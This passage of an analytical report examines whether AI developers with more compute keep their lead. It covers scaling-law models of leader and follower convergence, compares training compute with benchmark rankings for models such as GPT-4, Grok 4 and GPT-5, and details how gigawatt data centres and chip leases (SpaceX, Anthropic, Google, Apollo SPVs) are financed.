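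They use the scaling law from the Chinchilla work, where C is effective compute:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute can reduce only the first term of the loss, not the 1.7. At the start, $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ operations, which leaves a removable loss of 0.85. Hardware then improves 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader's budget also grows, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year. The table shows the equation's results over 15 years.

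| Year | Leader's budget | Meek model's removable loss | Leader's removable loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 19 |

The difference peaks a little after year three and then shrinks, even though the leader keeps increasing its spending. Both models are approaching the same floor on loss, and the leader gets there first and then has very little left to remove. Under the older scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues, in which loss falls more slowly with compute, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years, after which the difference still shrinks.

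They then convert loss into scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and again find a gap that opens and then closes. If a task requires five correct answers in a row instead of one, the leader's advantage lasts longer because small differences in accuracy multiply.

Evidence from actual models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models sold for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had quickly closed much of the gap to the best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But this is partly because running models has become cheaper, so the same price now buys a much larger model. When they used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared constant or even growing.

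A more recent study, Raman, Fang and Chen's *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), found convergence on LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The rating gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. When a developer trailed the best rival by an extra ten points in a category, its next release gained about 4.8 points more in that category. However, the tenth-ranked model tends to be closer to the first when the list has more good models. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose by a factor of 2.4, but some of them have enormous budgets. The study had no data on compute, so it can't show that the poorer developers are the ones catching up.

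### Small differences in loss

The difference in removable loss between the two models falls after year three, but the ratio, shown in the last column of the table, keeps growing. By year 15, the meek model has 19 times as much removable loss as the leader's model.

In Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a team that includes all three of the original researchers explains why the ratio can matter more. Suppose a task takes T tokens, and the model has a small, independent chance of going wrong at each one. If that chance is about equal to the removable loss L, then

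chance of success = e^(−L × T)

When L × T is small, the chance of failure is roughly L × T, so a model with a nineteenth of the loss can handle a task 19 times as long with the same chance of failure. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this ratio is only a rough guide. Halving the failure rate on a given task means halving the loss, which takes 2^(1/0.155), or roughly 90, times as much compute.

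Fogelson and colleagues use METR's time horizon to show how one trend can produce both results. They start a leader and a meek developer at GPT-4's level in March 2023 and assume the meek one follows the leader's path at about 0.55 times the speed. They estimate that after five years the leader succeeds at one-hour tasks 96% of the time and the meek developer 69%. After ten years that gap is less than three percentage points. But between years five and ten, the length of task that the leader can do half the time grows from 15 times the meek developer's to about 210 times, and the time lag grows from a little over two years to four and a half. They call these stylised estimates, not forecasts.

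They prove that the gap between two developers must eventually shrink toward zero on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, as long as both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On a measure without a limit, the gap usually doesn't disappear. It does so only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log(C)), where C is effective compute. So a falling gap on a test scored out of 100 partly reflects the cap on the score. Followers are catching up on that test, but they could still be falling behind on longer or harder tasks.

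The right measure depends on what people need the model to do. A programmer who checks an AI's work every hour gains little from a better model once the AI almost always gets an hour's work right, and a cheaper model will soon be good enough. But a programmer who wants to hand over a whole project has reason to keep paying for the best model. Some dangerous uses may be more like the hourly programmer's. Once a model can guide a novice through a harmful procedure, the number of people who can get such a model may matter much more than further improvement.

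The convergence result is also of little use for predicting the next few years. Gaps usually widen before they narrow, and the proof relies on the assumption that followers keep benefiting from better hardware and methods. If the leaders kept most of their new methods private, a follower could progress much more slowly, though it would still eventually catch up on any measure with a limit.

Competition between models is another exception. A cheap phone can beat the world chess champion, so a bigger computer doesn't help someone who only wants to beat people. But when two chess programs play each other, the one with more compute may keep winning even if both play far better than any human. The same could happen in trading or in a contest for a single contract, where being slightly better can be enough to win everything.

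## When the most compute did and did not produce the best model

AI developers differ in their methods, data and timing as well as their compute, so the one with the most compute may not have the best model. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, and this holds across hundreds of models of very different sizes. It is less useful for ranking a few leading models. "The most compute" can also mean several things.

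### Clusters, training runs and stocks

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the largest cluster, which is a group of chips that can work together on one job, such as a training run. It probably also had the largest training run, measured by the number of operations. But OpenAI probably had the largest stock of chips, counting all those it used for experiments, training and customers, wherever they were.

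Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, described xAI's first Colossus cluster, in Memphis, as the largest then in full operation, with about 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and about 30,000 newer GB200s. They left Google out of the comparison because it is so good at training one model across several data centres that it doesn't need the largest cluster.

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. That is about 51 days of work for 200,000 H100s. OpenAI's whole stock at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, could have done it in six days, if OpenAI had been able to join all its chips together and stop everything else. Epoch AI puts xAI's stock on the same date at 615,000, the smallest of the five leading American developers.

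Using chips is also different from owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but they use much of that capacity for advertising systems or cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) has much firmer evidence for OpenAI's chip stock than for Anthropic's. For OpenAI, it converts the company's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts of capacity into chips, then checks the result against reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion, which implies 1.64 million chips. For Anthropic, it relies mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI guessed that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year, so its stock could be well below the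 estimate.

### GPT-4 and the models that reached its scale

GPT-4 is the best example of the largest run producing the best model. Training it took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times as many as Google's PaLM 2. The largest PaLM 2 model came out two months later and scored 115 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. GPT-4 stayed in the lead for 352 days, longer than any model since.

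GPT-4's lead didn't end as soon as someone else trained a model with similar compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, and several came out before GPT-4 lost first place. The start-up Inflection trained Inflection-2 with 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations in late 2023. That December, Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵, more than twice as much as GPT-4. The index has no score for either model. Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral released in February 2024, took about half as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 121.

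Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on the index three days after Mistral Large came out. It led by about one point in one edition and a third of a point in a later one, so the two models were nearly tied. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about three-quarters of GPT-4's total.

That figure can't show whether compute mattered, though, because Epoch AI estimated it from the model's benchmark scores. For some models whose developers disclosed too little, the researchers fitted a curve to models with known compute, then read off how much compute a typical model would need for the same score. When they tested the method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Using these estimates to test whether compute explains scores is also circular, because a model that scored badly for the compute it used would get too low an estimate.

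By 2024, developers could reach GPT-4's level with much smaller training runs. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within a point of GPT-4 that June with a seventh of the compute. In December, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 131, five points higher than GPT-4, with less than a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. Phi-4 was trained partly on text generated by larger models, so its training compute understates the total compute needed to produce it.

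### The Grok models

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was a much larger run. Tom's Hardware reported Musk's claim that its pretraining had used ten times as much compute as Grok 2's, on 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI put the total at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in its 2025 list of large models and at 3.5 × 10²⁶ in a later table. The lower figure is closer to Musk's claim, since Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 is 3 × 10²⁵. Either would make Grok 3 at least 16 times as large as GPT-4.

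Grok 3 scored 139.1, ranking fourth on the index on its release date. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini were ahead by a few points. DeepSeek-R1 was ahead by less than a point and used about a hundredth of Grok 3's compute.

This comparison is a little unfair to Grok 3. xAI offered versions with and without reasoning, and the index score appears to be for one without, since Epoch AI lists no reasoning setting for it. Grok 3 beat every earlier non-reasoning model, as well as GPT-4.5, which came out ten days later. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the time, took this as a sign that more training compute was still a viable way to build more capable AI. That was a fair reading, but reasoning models were already further ahead.

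Grok 4 came much closer to first place. Training it took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and it scored 146.9, just behind OpenAI's o3-pro at 147.5, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5 passed both 29 days later with a score of 150. xAI has since fallen further behind. Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, scored 153.9, compared with 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, a gap of about seven months at the recent rate of progress. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has begun renting some of its chips to Anthropic and Google.

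### Llama 4

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, used a large training run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and scored within a point of the best model at the time. In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Maverick scored 133, almost 12 points behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate.

Meta used relatively little compute to train the released Llama 4 models, though they are often cited as proof that having many chips isn't enough. Epoch AI estimates that Maverick took 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a seventeenth of what Llama 3.1 405B took and less than DeepSeek-V3 took to reach the same score three months earlier. Scout took nearly twice as much compute as Maverick and scored lower.

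The larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, is a better example of a big run that disappointed. It was still in training when Meta announced it, and Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of its training compute was 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI later wrote that Behemoth didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models on benchmarks.

Little published evidence explains why Llama 4 fell short. One visible reason is that Meta launched it without a reasoning version, when the models at the top of the index all reasoned. That explains only part of the gap, because Maverick was also six points behind Grok 3. In *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, the forecasting company FutureSearch calls Llama 4 "a bust" and asks whether Meta's heavy spending on talent is working, but it doesn't identify a technical cause. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025, and the lab's Muse Spark model was about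 six points behind the leader in April 2026, half of Maverick's deficit.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's models are the clearest case of a smaller training run beating a larger one. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train and scored 137.6. GPT-5, released that August, took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵, about a sixth as much, and scored 150.

Epoch AI's 2025 list of large models gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which would remove this exception, but that figure was inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the run uses ranges of chips and days with a geometric mean of about 185 million chip-hours. At Grok 4's rate of operations per chip-hour, that is 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, the same as the larger estimate. Taken at face value, the two figures mean that GPT-4.5 scored like a typical model with a sixth of its compute, although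 some of that difference could be error in the inference.

*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, says that many people saw GPT-4.5 as disappointing. It quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, popularly called Claude 3.6 Sonnet. On the broader index, GPT-4.5 scored three points higher than that update and eight higher than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, so the extra compute did improve the model.

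Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal to advances in post-training. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that they let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new methods give the same result as $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the older ones. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

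OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because large models take more time and compute to run during post-training, and because OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more high-quality training data. Competitors, especially Anthropic in coding, were also pressing it to release something soon. A smaller model costs less to run, but Epoch AI doubts that this was decisive, since OpenAI could have distilled a larger model into a smaller one.

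GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI expects that GPT-5 took more compute once experiments are included. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The additional research may have reduced the compute OpenAI needed for the final run.

Epoch AI didn't expect the saving to last. It cited an estimate that developers were increasing the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows at that rate, it matches pretraining in eight months, and further growth then adds a lot to the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of good data or reinforcement learning tasks.

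OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and it went to the top of the index, but the prediction remains untested. The newest entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which run to 18 November, include no estimate of training compute for Astra or any other closed model from 2026. Informal guesses online put the year's largest closed models at around 10²⁷ operations, but they assume a number of chips and a three-month run, so they can't show which developer used the most compute.

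### The estimates side by side

The table lists ten models from the largest training run to the smallest. It leaves out models whose only known compute estimate came from their scores. The last column compares each model with the best one available at its release.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Epoch AI's confidence | Index score | Points behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 146.9 | 0.6 |
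| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 137.6 | 5.0 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 139.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 | Led |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Confident | 129.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 141.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.2 | Led |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 149.2 | 12.5 |
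| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 133.0 | 11.6 |

The seven models trained with at least as much compute as GPT-4 all scored within five points of the best, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. Two of the three models trained with less compute were ten months or more behind. So a large run seems to get a developer close to the front. Among the seven large runs, however, the best model was GPT-5, which used less than a fifth of the compute of any of the three largest.

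The table supports few general conclusions about winners. From Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, 17 models led the index. Epoch AI gives training compute for only two of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and marks both figures as speculative. The developers that disclose most about their compute, such as Meta and DeepSeek, have mostly trailed the leaders.

Models from one developer give a cleaner test, because the methods and data are nearly the same. Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes on the same day.

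| Model | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 115.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 125.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 |

Here more compute clearly produced a better model. Increasing compute about 6.6-fold added ten points, and a further 4.8-fold increase added 3.5. Gaining a few points near the top takes a large compute advantage, and a rival with better methods could easily cancel that gain.

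### Other reasons for the exceptions

The arrival of reinforcement learning explains the largest share of the exceptions. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base as DeepSeek-V3 with about 6% more compute, and the score rose by 6.6 points, almost twice what Meta gained from its last 4.8-fold increase. xAI greatly increased its use of reinforcement learning for Grok 4, which scored almost eight points higher than Grok 3 with at most about 1.4 times as much compute. For about a year, a developer that moved compute to reinforcement learning gained more than one that only used more compute.

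Timing made this worse for the biggest runs. A run that lasts three to five months ties up a developer's best cluster with methods it chose at the start. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were very large models of the older kind, released just as smaller reasoning models were passing them. A developer can add reinforcement learning to a large model afterwards, but the first developer to release a good smaller model may lead in the meantime.

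Data is harder to assess. In early 2026, FutureSearch ranked Anthropic last of five developers for access to data and first for model quality, and concluded that data matters less than people think. But its ranking mostly covered the data that companies collect from their own products, such as Google's Search and YouTube. It is weak evidence about the specialised examples and tasks that developers make or buy for post-training, which outsiders cannot compare across companies. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of these examples and tasks limited GPT-5.

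FutureSearch gives more weight to research skill, and its rankings suggest that skill matters far more than compute. It ranked xAI second for compute and Anthropic last. But it ranked Anthropic first for talent as well, and thought that this and Anthropic's use of AI in its own research would outweigh its disadvantages in data and compute.

Epoch AI's later estimates of each company's total chips make this puzzle smaller. FutureSearch had relied on the size of xAI's cluster and treated Anthropic's use of other companies' chips as a disadvantage. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was using about twice as many chips as xAI.

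| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Best index score, end of 2025 | Best index score, end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 155.1 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 153.1 | 154.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 150.0 | 162.5 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 133.0 | 154.3 |
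| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 146.9 | 153.9 |

At the end of 2025, the three developers with the most chips had the three best models, in the same order. The only mismatch was that Meta had more chips than xAI but a worse model, and by July 2026 Meta's model was slightly ahead. Total chip stock therefore fits the rankings better than cluster size does, probably because it includes the chips developers use for experiments. Anthropic is still an exception in 2026. It took first place with about two-thirds as many chips as OpenAI had the previous December, plausibly because of better research.

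Five companies are a small sample, however, and most of the ranges overlap. A good model could also lead to more compute, rather than the reverse. It attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips, and the company needs many of those chips to serve its customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, mostly after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made it the best-known AI company.

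## Gigawatt data centres and the money behind them

A successful model brings in money for more chips, and the largest developers now house those chips on campuses that draw as much electricity as a city. If only a few companies could ever have such a campus, a lead in compute might last for many years. This would require sites that are very expensive, slow to build and dependent on supplies that rivals struggle to get. Their owners would also have to keep rivals out, and the chips would have to stay valuable long enough for the head start to matter. Some of these conditions hold much better than others.

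### What a gigawatt costs

Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt costs about $41 billion, based on multiplying the cost of a 200-megawatt campus by five.

| Part of the site | 200 MW campus | 1 GW campus |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $5.6 billion | $28 billion |
| The data centre itself | $2.2 billion | $11 billion |
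| Extra power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion |

In the smaller campus, about 167 megawatts reaches the computers, and cooling and other overheads use the rest. A current Nvidia rack, a cabinet of 72 chips wired to work together, draws about 142 kilowatts, so the campus can power about 1,170 racks. A gigawatt campus could power nearly 5,900, or about 420,000 chips. Older data centres were designed for racks that drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, and many cannot house AI chips without an extensive refit.

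Van Nieuwerburgh projects that American developers will complete 183 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts after that. He puts total investment from 2025 to 2032 at about $10.3 trillion, or 3.6% of American GDP a year. Railway building averaged about 2.4% of GDP a year between 1865 and 1890, according to the March draft of his paper. The projection assumes that companies finish what they have planned, which is a big assumption because 183 gigawatts is about nine times the total capacity of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks worldwide.

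### The largest sites and their users

Epoch AI estimates that two sites had passed a gigawatt of IT power, the electricity that the computing hardware alone can draw, by the end of November 2026. It bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and what it knows about the chips.

| Site | Owner | Users | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million |
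| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.02 million |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 0.77 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 0.77 million |

Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%, so Abilene probably needs about a gigawatt in total as well. It has less power than New Carlisle but more compute, because New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, which do less computing per watt.

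Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and an error of that size could reorder most of the table. The top place also changes quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts.

Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Between then and May 2026, the record moved from one site to another seven times. In the first half of 2026, it went back and forth between Meta's Prometheus and Amazon's New Carlisle.

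### How long a rival would need

A newcomer that raised $41 billion tomorrow would still need one to two years to find a site, connect it to the grid and install the chips. Companies that already have large sites could use that time to copy the new method that had persuaded investors to back the newcomer. Rivals needed only about four months to learn how to build reasoning models.

The delay matters more because the largest sites keep growing. If the record size keeps doubling every seven months, the largest site will be 3.3 times as big in one year and 11 times as big in two. A newcomer that ordered an exact copy of today's largest site would open it with between a tenth and a third of the compute of the largest site at that time.

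Actual build times roughly match the one-to-two-year figure. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Colossus 2 had no working chips at the end of February 2025, 280,000 H100-equivalents eight months later, and 1.48 million after 21 months. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is slower. Epoch AI recorded no compute there in December 2024 and expected none before the end of 2026.

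The best-known exception is Colossus 1, also in Memphis. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* reports that xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the 300-megawatt site in 122 days by converting a closed Electrolux factory. The 122 days probably cover only the first stage, because Epoch AI counts 100,000 H100-equivalents there in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. Even so, xAI went from almost no chips of its own to the largest site in the world in well under a year.

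### Power and memory

Electricity is often harder to get than money. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that securing grid capacity, transmission and permits can take several years, and that this limits new sites in many places more than land does. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that an empty field is no substitute for a site with a large grid connection and finished permits. Anthropic and its data-centre partner Fluidstack therefore worked with several developers that already controlled such sites, so they could build at several of them at the same time.

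Chips depend on an equally narrow supply chain. Van Nieuwerburgh lists advanced processors, high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need beside them) and the factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC among the possible bottlenecks. A shortage at any point delays everyone, including companies that already have large sites.

But a shortage hurts some companies more than others. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that it could make existing sites more valuable by limiting future competition. Something similar happened with chips in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, most likely because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Owners could charge more for chips they already had running, which raised costs for companies that needed them.

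### Renting from a competitor

A company can avoid building its own site if a rival rents it capacity. In May 2026 SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, agreed to rent chips in both Colossus sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus for SpaceX's stock market listing (quoted in Willison, 2026). The prospectus also said that SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 at the time.

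The deal covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*, a French article based on the prospectus. The price comes to about $5.30 per chip-hour, compared with the $1.50 to $3 that Epoch AI assumed when it estimated the cost of GPT-4.5. Some of the chips are newer and faster than those OpenAI used, but Epoch AI also suspects Anthropic paid a large premium.

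Anthropic has since rented much more. It has committed to pay up to $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, from December 2026, according to its own filing, cited in Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Google, which has far more chips than SpaceX, has also agreed to rent capacity from it, for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to a filing reported in Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026).

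SpaceX had several reasons to rent its chips out. It used less than half of the computing capacity at Colossus in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, citing a New York Times investigation. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays between the sites and mismatched chips. In August, Elon Musk temporarily renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete".

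Renting out computing capacity has become a large part of SpaceX's business. In the third quarter of 2026, one customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's $14.58 billion in revenue, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg's source identified the customer as Anthropic. An owner that depends on a rival's rent has a strong reason to keep renting to that rival. Musk said in November that Anthropic wanted significantly more capacity.

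A developer that rents its chips is still less secure than one that owns them. Under the May terms, SpaceX could have taken its chips back with 90 days' notice, and Anthropic would have had to find hundreds of thousands of others in a tight market. SpaceX might have done so if it came to believe that it could gain more by using the chips for its own models than by renting them out. So far it has had no such reason, and the contracts have mostly moved chips from a developer that couldn't use them all to one with more customers than it could serve.

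### How fast the chips lose value

AI chips get about 30% more cost-effective each year. In a balanced market, the rent for a given amount of computing should therefore fall by about 23% a year, to about 27% of its original level after five years. If a company with a large stock of chips stopped buying more, rivals could soon match its computing power for much less money.

Rents rose by 30% in 2026 instead. Owners earned roughly 70% more than this simple calculation predicts (1.30 / 0.77), so old chips kept their value unusually well. This may not last, because it depends on demand growing faster than the supply of new chips. *Where Are They Now?* (2026), published in the property investors' magazine *PREA Quarterly*, warned that chips were losing value faster than their leases ran.

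In Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Financing Deal With Apollo*, SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, claims that the company recovers its AI infrastructure investments in less than a year. The claim isn't easy to check against SpaceX's published accounts. In the third quarter its AI division made an operating profit of $431 million and invested $16.44 billion, but the profit is low partly because the division also pays to develop Grok.

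The buildings last longer than the chips, but they can also become outdated. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that future chips may need more power and cooling than today's buildings can provide, and that refitting the buildings would be expensive.

A site also loses its rank much faster than its chips wear out. Colossus 1 had the most compute of any site for about nine months, until June 2025. By May 2026 the largest site had 2.7 times as much compute as Colossus 1, and SpaceX had rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. A developer therefore has to keep buying compute to keep its lead, which it can do only as long as someone provides the money.

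### From a lease to a data centre

The companies that build most of these sites can no longer pay for them out of earnings. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet spent about $97 billion on capital investment in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the total to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed the cash their businesses generate. Outside investors now supply a growing share of the money, usually by lending against promised rent.

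SpaceX's latest chip purchase is a good example. On 26 October 2026 it disclosed a commitment to lease chips from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo, with total principal payments of about $40 billion. Sriram, in *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing*, reported the terms for Reuters from the filing, and UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* relays further details from CNBC. The deal works like this:

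1. SpaceX promises to lease Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Vera Rubin, for a little over five years.
2. Saturn Funding Trust, a company that exists only for this deal (a special-purpose vehicle, or SPV), sells notes to investors. A note is a loan that investors can trade.
3. The trust passes the money to another company, which buys the chips and owns them.
4. The chips arrive in batches from the first half of 2027, and each batch starts its own lease.
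5. SpaceX's lease payments go towards paying the investors back with interest.

The trust planned to issue $40.2 billion of securities, including $27.2 billion of senior Class A notes, which have first claim on the money, and $2.4 billion of riskier Class B notes. The remaining $10.6 billion must be in other classes. The rating agency Moody's gave preliminary ratings of A3 to Class A and Baa1 to Class B, both investment grade. CNBC put the whole package at $44 billion.

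The SPV keeps the debt off SpaceX's balance sheet, but SpaceX still owes the rent, and a representative of the rating agency KBRA said that it would have to record the lease liabilities once the leases began. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains in *Financing the Data Center Boom* that such structures let large technology companies pay for data centres without weakening the financial ratios that their credit ratings depend on.

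Repaying $40 billion over five years comes to about $670 million a month before interest. From December 2026, Anthropic and Google should together be paying SpaceX about $4 billion a month, well above those repayments, but this rent also has to cover the cost of the chips they are using now. Both can also leave long before the new leases end. Anthropic can give 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027, and Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, reports from a SpaceX filing that Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. If they did, SpaceX would still be committed to five years of payments on chips that had lost some of their tenants.

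### When the borrower needs a guarantor

SpaceX could raise this money partly because it also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. When Anthropic announced $50 billion of data-centre plans in November 2025, it had no such businesses and its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced how it still attracted nearly $50 billion in loans with its suppliers' help.

Of that money, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. An SPV called AI XPV Platform borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, and it then covers most of what the investors are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Broadcom guarantees two of the three kinds of debt that investors hold.

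| Debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above Treasury bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

The B investors lent against Anthropic's promise and the resale value of the chips, and they charged 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 investors. Epoch AI treats that difference as an upper limit on what the guarantee is worth, because the A2 investors also get their money back first.

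The other $15.2 billion pays for buildings. At five sites, separate project companies have borrowed to build 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity, which Fluidstack will lease and pass on to Anthropic. This is project finance, in which lenders rely on one project's future rent and assets instead of a parent company's general credit. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At the Lake Mariner site, the developer TeraWulf gave Google rights to buy its shares in return. The debt for that site still carries 7.75% interest.

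These deals provide a rough check on Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt of total power, or about $49 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The chip debt comes to at most $34.5 billion per gigawatt and the building debt to about $10.6 billion, or up to about $45 billion in total, excluding the developers' own money.

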